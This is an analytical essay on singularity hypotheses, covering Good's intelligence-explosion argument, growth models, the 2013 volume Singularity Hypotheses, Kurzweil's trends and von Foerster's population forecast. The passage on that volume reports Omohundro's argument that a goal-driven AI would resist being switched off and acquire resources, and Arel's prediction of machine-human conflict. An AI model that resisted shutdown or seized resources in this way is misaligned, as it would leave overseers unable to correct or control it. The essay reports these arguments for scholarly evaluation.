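# Singularity hypotheses: the arguments for rapid growth in intelligence and how they are judged

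## What a singularity hypothesis claims

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that a specific quantity, most often the intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a break in human history. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed such ideas since the 1950s, and philosophers and economists later joined them. The best-known version rests on a short argument in a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which later writers date to 1965 or 1966.

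In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would do it better than people can, and so could produce a machine better than itself. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

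Good's argument leaves one step implicit. The definition implies only that the machine is a better designer than its human builders. To conclude that it could design a machine better than itself, one has to add that it was the best its builders could do, and that a better designer could do better. This is plausible if there is room for improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good also left implicit that the step repeats, with each AI system creating a better one. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

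They might well fizzle out, since nothing in Good's premises fixes the size of each step. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points on some scale, the third beats the second by 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, and the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion needs a further premise about how the gains grow, and most of the later dispute is about that premise. (The philosopher David Chalmers has since laid the argument out in numbered steps.)

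Good meant progress that was very fast but finite. In an earlier sketch, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" progress in science at that point, which he explained in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought the odds were against it.

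### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), while Good wrote of an "explosion". Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept progressing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero, and both men, as mathematicians, would have known that meaning. Ulam did not record which of them chose the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence.

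Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the term its current use. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, and wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

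Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited the word to von Neumann but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. So from early on the word referred both to accelerating technology and to the arrival of minds that would make the future impossible for us to predict. A reader may also take it to mean growth that goes to infinity, and none of these three ideas implies the others.

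### Quantity, acceleration, discontinuity

On a looser definition, which keeps what the versions have in common, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will undergo accelerated growth and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes this definition from Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by advocates and critics.

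Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the best-known version is false, then specifies each part. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows because the agents improve themselves. The growth is exponential or faster for a sustained period. The discontinuity is a situation in which agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people determine humanity's fate. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, gave a narrower list: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence (an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field) replaces the unspecified quantity. Runaway growth in economic output, without any mind above the human level, could therefore satisfy the older definition but would fail the newer one.

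Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence may cause a break in history without accelerating. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below it. People are bad at telling apart levels of less-than-human intelligence, so for a long time the machines seem to make no progress. They then cross the narrow human range and keep improving at the same rate, which shocks observers.

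Accelerating growth is not enough either. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. Thorstad notes that forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This growth was hardly a rupture in history, so he insists that the growth in intelligence must be sustained. The advocates he cites have large increases in mind. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

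Commenters on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, challenged the word "sustained". One could not see why a singularity would need more than a few days of explosive growth, since the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their fate. Thorstad replied that acceleration that soon dies away produces something like the population curve. He added that one could instead posit a single great leap, but that this would abandon the appeal to recursive self-improvement that was supposed to support the hypothesis.

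Part of this dispute is only apparent. In the paper, growth must be sustained through many orders of magnitude, which could take just a few days if the growth were fast enough. The real disagreement is about how large the discontinuity must be. If machines only have to overtake people by a modest margin, the hypothesis needs far less growth than Thorstad argues against. If the gap must be as large as the one between a human and a mouse, his demand for an argument that covers the whole distance is fair.

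### Three schools under one name

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people kept combining three different theses, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Yudkowsky called one school Accelerating Change and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when artificial intelligence will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as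 smart as it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. It holds that intelligence produces technology, and that once technology produces greater intelligence, the process reinforces itself. The strong version compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. In a piece of uranium larger than the critical mass, each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. If each improvement in intelligence likewise triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence keeps increasing and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

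Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. He gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast conflicts with the strong Event Horizon thesis, under which the world after that arrival is unpredictable. It also conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion thesis, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once minds ran at the speed of transistors.

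Even the core claims can be held separately. Someone can believe that technology accelerates and doubt that any machine will surpass people, or expect superhuman minds only after a century of slow progress and still think that what follows them can't be predicted. Evidence for one claim therefore may not support another. A century of smooth growth in hardware supports Accelerating Change, but it is very weak evidence about whether one improvement in intelligence will lead to more than one other. When a forecast for a particular date fails, that counts against the strong claim about smooth curves but not against Good's argument.

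Sandberg, who counted nine meanings in the literature, found the same three main groups. Outside these groups, a few writers use "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. This is nearly the opposite of runaway growth, and Yudkowsky dismissed it as a mere definition with no premises or conclusion. Another meaning is infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, find that plausible, according to Sandberg, but some people have assumed from the word that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so have ignored the subject as unphysical.

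### Kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant and its growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage keeps rising, and such growth is singular when the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date.

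Exponential growth is slower than people tend to think. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic.

The equation dA/dt = kAʳ, which Ord discusses as the standard starting point, yields several of these cases. Here A is the capability of an AI system, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Growth is linear if r = 0 and exponential if r = 1. If r is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A tends to infinity at a finite date.

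The table compares three quantities that all start at 1. One gains 0.5 a year, one doubles every two years, and one obeys dA/dt = 0.25A².

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

In the last column, each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before: two years, one year, six months, three months. This is because doubling A quadruples its rate of growth, while the distance to the next doubling is only twice as long. The doubling times add up to four years, so A doubles infinitely many times within that period.

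With any ordinary measurement error and no agreed scale for intelligence, an observer in year 2 could not tell which process is under way. During the first two years the exponential and the hyperbola never differ by more than about 6 per cent, and the hyperbola is the lower of the two. By year 3 the exponential has reached 2.83 and the hyperbola 4. Six months later the hyperbola is more than twice as high as the exponential.

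Super-exponential growth is not always singular. Suppose that successive doublings took two years, one year, two-thirds of a year, half a year, and so on, with each taking two years divided by its number in the sequence. The percentage growth rate would rise without limit, but the doubling times would not add up to a finite total, so the quantity would never become infinite. Ord gives dA/dt = A log A as an example of such growth, and says that whether growth is singular depends on how quickly each round of improvement can shorten.

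Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the predicted infinity to occur. He treats it as physicists often treat singularities in their models, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before the predicted date. Some growth theorists go further and reject any model that produces infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because an abstract model of a complicated process can describe part of it well without holding for all time.

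He seems right about that, but how much it matters depends on when the model fails. In the table, the hyperbola passes 1,000 about a day and a half before the end of year 4. If the model broke down only then, the missing infinity would make no practical difference. If it broke down in year 2.5, A would have reached 2.67, against 2.38 for the exponential, and hardly anyone would have noticed the difference. We can't use the equation to predict which of these will happen, because it omits the limiting factor.

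World population is a real example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of population growth. Thorstad recounts that, under this model, continued growth would make the number of people infinite by 2026. Population departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s, at around 4 billion.

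## The 2013 volume Singularity Hypotheses and how it sorted the claims

Von Foerster's population model was precise enough for the data to show that it was wrong. Few claims about a technological singularity in the 2000s were precise enough to test in this way, and the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* was an attempt to improve them. Its editors were Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Springer published it in April 2013 with a 2012 copyright date, so both years appear in citations.

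When the book came out, the singularity was "(barely) a fringe academic topic", Amnon Eden recalled three years later. He was announcing a follow-up report, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which he presented as "Conclusions from the Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate". Critics had called the idea pseudo-science, or "the rapture of the nerds", and Eden and his fellow editors partly agreed. Advocates disagreed about the causes and timing of a singularity, and even about whether it was an event or a period, so the editors doubted that there was one coherent notion. They wanted it restated as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before scientists took it up.

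To that end they put fifteen questions to possible contributors, including economists, biologists and futurists. They asked what the hypothesis claims and what could refute it. They also asked which measurements show that progress is accelerating, whether Moore's law is on a par with the laws of thermodynamics, and what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

The editors' definition, acceleration plus discontinuity, is a reasonable way to choose essays, but it doesn't make the hypothesis falsifiable because it leaves open which quantity accelerates, how fast it must grow and how large the break must be. No observation could disprove a prediction that some quantity will speed up and at some point transform human life, so the individual authors had to supply the numbers.

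### Four parts and two kinds of mind

The volume has nineteen chapters after the introduction, divided into four parts. The contributors to Part I think machine superintelligence is probable. Muehlhauser and Salamon set out the case for an intelligence explosion, Schmidhuber reviews progress in AI, Loosemore and Goertzel reply to objections, and Arel predicts conflict with people. Part II is about the values such machines would have. In Part III, Pearce and Koene look forward to enhanced or uploaded humans, Bray doubts that anyone can soon simulate a brain, and Roden asks what "posthuman" means. Part IV contains the sceptical chapters. Horvitz and Selman report on a panel of AI researchers. Modis expects a slowdown, as do Plebe and Perconti. Proudfoot's chapter and one by the Bringsjords and Bello compare belief in the singularity to religion. Chaisson accepts the acceleration but thinks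 the coming break is no more important than earlier ones.

Seventeen of the nineteen chapters have at least one printed comment. Steinhart's online table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists none for Roden's chapter or the one by Yampolskiy and Fox. The sceptics' chapters also received comments. Vinge commented on three of them, Kurzweil answered Modis, and Yudkowsky answered Plebe and Perconti. In Part II, Jordi Vallverdú responded to Muehlhauser and Helm, and the economist Robin Hanson responded to Miller. The philosopher Colin Allen responded to Yudkowsky and, with Wendell Wallach, to Omohundro.

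The book's main division is between two scenarios, which Eden and colleagues call "very different". One is an intelligence explosion among software minds. In the other, people use technology to amplify their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges. The editors' scenarios differ in whose minds become superintelligent, while Yudkowsky's three schools disagree about how change proceeds and whether anyone can foresee it.

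The boundary between the AI and posthuman scenarios is blurred. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The editors put it on the posthuman side because it starts from a human being, while Muehlhauser and Salamon, in Part I, treat it as one way to build AI. The two scenarios also don't need different mechanisms. Pearce expects people to edit their own genes with the help of AI, in a feedback loop much like Good's. The division is therefore useful for asking who would inherit the future, but less useful for asking whether growth would accelerate, which depends on how strong the feedback is in each case.

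### If machines become superintelligent

Six of the chapters are mainly about what would happen after machines overtook people. Arel, an electrical engineer, makes the strongest claim, that conflict is inevitable. He expects general AI to combine deep learning, which would work out the state of the world from raw data, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Usually such a system maximises the sum of its expected rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Arel thinks this makes the system too short-sighted, and proposes that it maximise the expected sum of "surprises", rₖ − ρₖ. Here rₖ is the reward at step k, and ρₖ is a moving average of rewards so far:

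ρₖ = (1 − α)ρₖ₋₁ + αrₖ, with α between 0 and 1.

A machine built this way gets used to the reward it receives. Suppose α = 0.1 and a machine with no previous reward starts to receive 10 units at every step. Its surprise is 9 units at the first step, 8.1 at the second, and below 1 by the twenty-second. To stay pleasantly surprised, the machine needs a higher reward. Arel concludes that it will strive without limit, come to see people as obstacles, and face hostility from people, who will see it as a threat.

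His equation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The surprises over any period add up to (1 − α)/α times the net rise in the moving average, or nine times the rise in this example. With a maximum reward of 10, the machine can therefore never collect more than 90 units in total, no matter how long it runs or what it does. Once its average reaches the maximum, it has nothing further to gain. The machine would be perpetually dissatisfied, as Arel claims, only if a higher reward were always available. A satisfied machine could still be dangerous, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from cutting off its supply of reward.

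Arel suggests educating the public and capping the machine's memory and computing power, though he expects some governments to ignore any cap. "Can't we just talk?", a comment by the computer scientist William Rapaport, does not address the equations. Rapaport observes that people also try to increase their own well-being and are sometimes a danger to humanity, and that they have found ways to reduce that danger. He argues that anything with general intelligence would have to understand language and reason consciously, so we could hope to negotiate with it.

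This is a good answer to the claim of inevitability, and it works best for machines near the human level. Negotiation also requires each side to have something the other wants. In a passage Hanson quotes in his comment, Muehlhauser and Salamon say people could offer superior machines nothing the machines couldn't produce better themselves. So whether negotiation would help depends partly on how far ahead the machines get.

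Omohundro raises a similar worry with a simpler argument. His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win while it is off, and a reason to acquire more hardware, because that would help it win. He argues that rational systems in general have such "drives", and he lists self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement. His remedy is to build tightly limited systems first and use them to develop more powerful ones safely. Self-improvement is the important drive for an intelligence explosion, but it gives a system only a motive to improve, and each gain may still be harder to achieve than the last.

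Muehlhauser and Helm think we should aim to give a machine our own goals before it becomes too powerful to correct, but that this is hard because nobody can say exactly what we want. They use thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and that people don't know their own values well. They recommend starting from ideal preference theories, on which what matters is roughly what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly.

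Hanson objects to fixing our successors' values in advance. His comment was about Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, but it also applies here. Hanson argues that as change speeds up, people live alongside more powerful younger generations whose values they dislike, whether those descendants are machines or "biological meat". Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. To guarantee success with AI, either every team must agree to use good values or the first team to succeed must stop all the others. He calls this "value totalitarianism" and distrusts the concentration of power it would require, though he admits it belongs among the options.

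Hanson is right about the concentration of power, but his comparison with children is weaker, because children share nearly all of their parents' biology and much of their upbringing. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that a superintelligence need not have most of the properties we associate with minds. They say we miss this because we picture every mind as being like our own. Their argument removes a reason for confidence that a superintelligence would resemble us. But we can infer little from the size of the space about which minds will exist, because engineers don't choose from it at random and may have good reasons to build something fairly familiar.

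Yudkowsky's chapter is about friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably benefits people. He too stresses how radically a superintelligence might differ from us, and he thinks the greatest danger is that people decide too early that they understand AI.

Even if somebody worked out how to make AI friendly, a company might not use the method. Miller, an economist, points out that a business that created general AI could earn trillions for its investors, but could also bring about a singularity that made money worthless. If money would lose its value whether the machine created universal abundance or killed everyone, the company's shares would be worthless both ways. An investor who looks only at financial returns would then have no reason to pay for making abundance more likely than extinction. Miller warns that such a firm might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for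 friendly AI.

These chapters assume rapid growth more than they argue for it. Yampolskiy and Fox say that the first general AIs "may improve themselves to far-above-human levels" and build on that claim. Muehlhauser and Helm start from what "many researchers have argued". Arel offers a little more argument. He thinks the singularity will follow "with high probability" once general AI exists, and he points to ever denser chips, but he finds the rate of progress difficult to predict.

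The assumption of rapid growth matters more to some of the arguments than to others. Omohundro's robot has a reason to resist being switched off however slowly it improves, and people would still disagree about their values if AI took two centuries to overtake them. But slow growth would give people time to notice and correct a machine's bad behaviour while they were still in charge. Muehlhauser and Helm's demand that we settle the goals beforehand is most urgent if growth is too fast to allow such corrections.

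### The exchange around Chalmers, and the reviews

Philosophers were holding a parallel debate in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where Chalmers published his analysis of the singularity in 2010. Awret (2012) recounts in *Introduction* that, after that year's Tucson consciousness conference, he and Chalmers agreed the subject would suit a special issue. The responses filled two issues. In *The singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers (2012) counted 26 contributions and maintained that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent them.

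Several people took part in both projects, including Schmidhuber, Goertzel, Yampolskiy and Hanson. The journal's contributors had the advantage of a common target, Chalmers's argument, and because he had numbered his premises, a critic could say which one he rejected. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, for instance, attacked the step from machines smarter than people to machines much smarter than people. According to Awret, he thought greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. The journal also gave much more space to consciousness and to whether a person would survive being uploaded.

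The book's contributors had fifteen questions in common but no shared argument. On the blog where Eden and colleagues collected reviews, the futurist David Wood praised the project but complained that the writers were often "speaking right past each other". The sociologist Ted Goertzel, whose son Ben co-wrote one of the chapters, thought many of the sceptics attacked straw men and criticised Kurzweil's popular books instead of the more careful essays in the same volume. The forecasting scholar Harold Linstone, by contrast, found the sceptical part the most provocative, and regretted only that the book neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject. A review on the blog *Bayesian Investor* described the papers as being of "widely varying quality".

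Akop Nazaretyan, who studied long-run trends, reviewed the volume for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2014. He had just published *Nonlinear Futures*, a book on forecasting from "mega-history", and in the review he cited his own work and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wrote in an endorsement on the page for Eden and colleagues' book that the theory lacked any discussion of whether the necessary kind of self-improvement might be provably impossible, just as it is provably impossible to write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski looked forward to empirical models that could test the scenarios, and considered the volume a possible first step towards them.

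The most serious omission for such models was a measured rate of return to AI research. Judging whether an intelligence explosion would sustain itself requires knowing how much progress researchers have gained from each increase in effort. The trends in the book don't show this. Schmidhuber reports that computing power per euro was growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which measures only output. If a constant number of engineers achieved that growth, machines that added to their number could speed it up a great deal, but the data would be far less encouraging if the industry had to multiply its research staff every decade to sustain it.

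## Accelerating change: the argument from long-run trends

Schmidhuber's figure for computing power describes one of many trends in technological performance. For more than a century, people have used such trends to argue that a break in history is coming. They claim that technology as a whole has accelerated in a regular pattern that can be extended into the future. Eden and colleagues set out this "Argument from Acceleration" in four steps: (1) technological progress has long been accelerating; (2) there are good reasons to think the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades; (3) if it does, our achievements will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies; (4) so this transformation is likely.

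The argument is inductive, and none of its steps involves machines that design machines. Someone can accept it without knowing why technology accelerates. This makes it easier to defend than Good's argument while the trend lasts, but it doesn't help in judging when the trend might stop.

The American writer Henry Adams proposed a version in 1904, measuring progress by the amount of coal a society burns. According to Eden and colleagues, his 1909 essay probably contains the first picture of history as a curve approaching a vertical line. Adams divided history into phases, each shorter than the last, and his formulas put the end of the sequence at about 2025. Eden and colleagues found this "remarkably close" to modern forecasts. I don't give the agreement much weight, because the modern forecasters also extended a series of shrinking epochs, and 2025 has already passed.

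### Kurzweil's law

The best-known modern version of this argument is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks two feedback loops drive both. In one, each stage produces better methods for creating the next. In the other, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which speed up its development further. He concludes that the rate of progress itself grows exponentially, doubling about every ten years by his estimate.

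If the rate of progress starts at one year's worth per calendar year and doubles every decade, a century contains almost 15,000 years' worth. Kurzweil's figure for the twenty-first century is 20,000 years, because he also expects the doublings to come closer together.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. He plotted their speed per thousand dollars on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. Such growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, and he says that growth rates stay finite, with no mathematical rupture. His singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of the curve, when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced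 people to follow.

An exponential curve has no such phase, however. Plotted from 1900 to 2000, it seems to shoot upwards in the 1980s, but if you extend the same plot to 2050, it seems flat until the 2030s. A double exponential has a rising percentage growth rate, but it too has no year at which it turns vertical. So Kurzweil can't get a date from the shape of the curve. He has to compare the machines with something such as the human brain, and the reliability of the date depends on that comparison.

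It is also uncertain whether the doubling time is shrinking. Schmidhuber's range of 100 to 1,000 times per decade, published about eleven years after Kurzweil's essay, amounts to a doubling every 12 to 18 months, which is no faster than Kurzweil's figure for 2001. The second feedback loop also can't continue forever, because spending on computing can outgrow the economy only until it makes up a large part of it.

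### Choosing the milestones

Computing is a single technology, so advocates who want to show that progress as a whole accelerates usually cite lists of historic events. Kurzweil notes that the first steps of life took billions of years, while *Homo sapiens* evolved in a few hundred thousand years. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two.

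Schmidhuber's chapter in the 2013 volume has a neater list. He takes 2040 as a point of convergence and counts backwards in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. This gives 1960, 1880, 1720 and 1400, and eventually about 3100 BC (64 lifetimes) and about 8200 BC (128 lifetimes). Near each date he finds a turning point, such as the start of the industrial revolution, the first civilisations with writing, or the beginnings of agriculture. He also warns that the pattern may come from how people remember. We remember many recent events and lump distant ones together, which alone would make the intervals seem to shrink.

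His warning is serious because remembering more of the recent past can make change seem to accelerate. Suppose a chronicler remembers ten events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before it, and ten from the nine thousand years before that. The average gap between remembered events falls from 900 years to 90 and then to 10, regardless of how fast change actually occurred. A chronicler with the same habits in 1500 would have seen the gaps shrink in the same way toward the sixteenth century.

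The curve also depends on how broadly each event is defined. Kurzweil's list counts the World Wide Web as a separate paradigm shift, while a list-maker may put a hundred thousand years of improvements to stone tools into one entry. If an archaeologist divided stone tools as finely as Kurzweil divides computing, the early gaps would be shorter and the acceleration weaker. A fair test would need a rule for what counts as a milestone, fixed before anyone looked at the dates.

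Chaisson, an astrophysicist, measures a physical quantity, energy rate density, rather than relying on lists of memorable events. It is the energy that flows through a system each second per unit of mass. The Sun gives out about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a resting person about 1.5. Humanity's total energy use divided by the combined mass of all human bodies is about 50 watts per kilogram. Chaisson arranges galaxies, stars, planets, living things and societies by when they appeared, and finds that energy rate density has risen faster and faster.

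This measure avoids memory bias, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. The human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram, while a 150-kilogram car engine producing 100 kilowatts delivers more than 600. Even if Chaisson's whole curve is correct, it is not evidence about whether machines will outthink people.

### Population and output

Economists have better data than the makers of lists, at least for recent centuries, and one of them, Michael Kremer, offered an explanation for the trend. Ord writes that Kremer studied population over the last million years in 1993 and found that the growth rate had risen substantially and was roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time.

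His explanation starts from the fact that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A larger population has more ideas, so its technology improves faster. For most of history people lived near subsistence, and better technology let the land feed more people, who then had more ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to population N, then dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C, and N follows a hyperbola.

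Kremer's second piece of evidence didn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several human populations from one another. When Europeans reached the other regions, from around 1500 onward, the Old World had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. This is the order the theory predicts. The sample is small, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals, but the comparison supports the mechanism as well as the trend.

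Total output should grow faster than population in such a world. Population is inversely proportional to the time remaining. If output per person rises in proportion to population, total output is inversely proportional to the square of that time. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports this pattern, a "quadratic" hyperbola, in estimates of world output from year 1 to 1973.

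In a 2000 paper, Hanson proposed a different shape. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with a series of exponential modes, in each of which the economy doubled at a steady pace. It doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry, so each new mode was between 100 and 250 times faster than the one before. Another speedup of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within the next century.

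The evidence is weak because the series contains only two jumps and the early data are poor. Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so researchers estimate it from guesses about population and an assumed income near subsistence. A hyperbola and a sequence of exponentials, each faster than the last, can both fit such data, but they give very different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should already be rising year by year, whereas on Hanson's account it could stay level for decades and then jump with little warning from the trend.

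### The population forecast for 2026

Von Foerster's hyperbola, which made world population infinite in 2026, came with an exact date, 13 November. He and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They fitted this equation to them in 1960:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The equation typically deviated from the data by about 7 per cent, and the paper gave an uncertainty of five and a half years for the date at which N becomes infinite. It too suggested a mechanism. Most animals compete with one another more as they become crowded, but people can communicate, so a larger population might form a stronger coalition against nature and multiply faster.

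Von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite, and he chose the precise day as a joke because it was his birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. But he and his co-authors defended the curve as a guide to the decades ahead. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also expected the principle behind the curve to hold for at least three more generations.

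The table compares the equation's mid-year values with actual population, in billions.

| Year | 1960 equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

World population stayed above the forecast curve for more than three decades after 1960. Umpleby, who followed the forecast for years, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population fell below its curve in about 1993.

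By then the growth rate had long since stopped rising as the equation required. It peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The equation required the rate to reach 1.9 per cent a year by 1975 and 3.8 per cent by 2000, but the actual rate in 2000 was about 1.3 per cent. Anyone who watched only the total population would have thought the forecast a success for thirty years after its central assumption had failed. Writers disagree about when population stopped following the hyperbola because some look at the growth rate and others at the total.

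The economic demographer Dean Spears explains the failure in the same Popular Science article. Population had soared mainly because fewer children died, and women weren't having many more babies. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have smaller families once most children survive. Education, work, city life and contraception pushed births down further. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. This is close to the target of just above two that von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed, and it was reached mostly without the control mechanism they had called for.

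Researchers kept fitting hyperbolas after the equation failed. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date of infinite population to about 2040 and found no clear deviation in the data so far. But its formula gives 8 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and 17 billion for 2026. Yakovenko puts the date at 2030 and finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. He needs a slower curve for the earlier data, and that curve reaches infinity in 3130. By his figures, someone extrapolating in 1700 would have put the date eleven centuries too late, so Charlemagne's supposed foresight looks like an accident of the estimates available in 1960.

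Even the modern data fix the date only loosely. Yakovenko cites a study by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* shows that 2100 also fits fairly well with an exponent of 1.17. A small change in the assumed exponent thus moves the predicted date by seventy years.

Yakovenko's replacement curve bends the hyperbola over so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, and it fits well up to 2023. But there were already about 8.3 billion people in 2026, though his World Bank figures run slightly below the United Nations' count. *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), a United Nations summary of projections, puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. I would trust these projections over any curve fitted to the total, because they build on births and deaths, which are what changed in the 1960s.

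### S-curves and their ceilings

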